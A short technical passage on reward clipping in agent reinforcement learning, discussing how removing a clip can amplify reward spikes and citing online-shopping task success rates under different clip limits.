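- **A run with the clip lifted stays in range.** Apart from random variation, training with and without the clip is identical until the first reward beyond the limit. After that, the unclipped run gives the spike its full weight and reinforces whatever behavior came before it. A leftover fault that a clipped run would dampen can then become obvious. This calls for a disposable copy of the agent, with the finite check still on.

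Removing a clip can also show that the clip was doing harm. In the online shopping tasks of *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the small model succeeded in 63.0% of tasks with progress rewards clipped at ±0.3, and in 67.7% with a limit of ±1, which these rewards can never exceed. A comparison model without progress rewards reached 65.9%, so the tighter clip turned the gain from progress rewards into a loss. It was cutting legitimate rewards, because opening or abandoning a product changes several requirements at once. The team chose between the settings on the same 256 tasks it reports, which may overstate the better one's result, but a second training run with the tighter clip reached a similar 63.2%.
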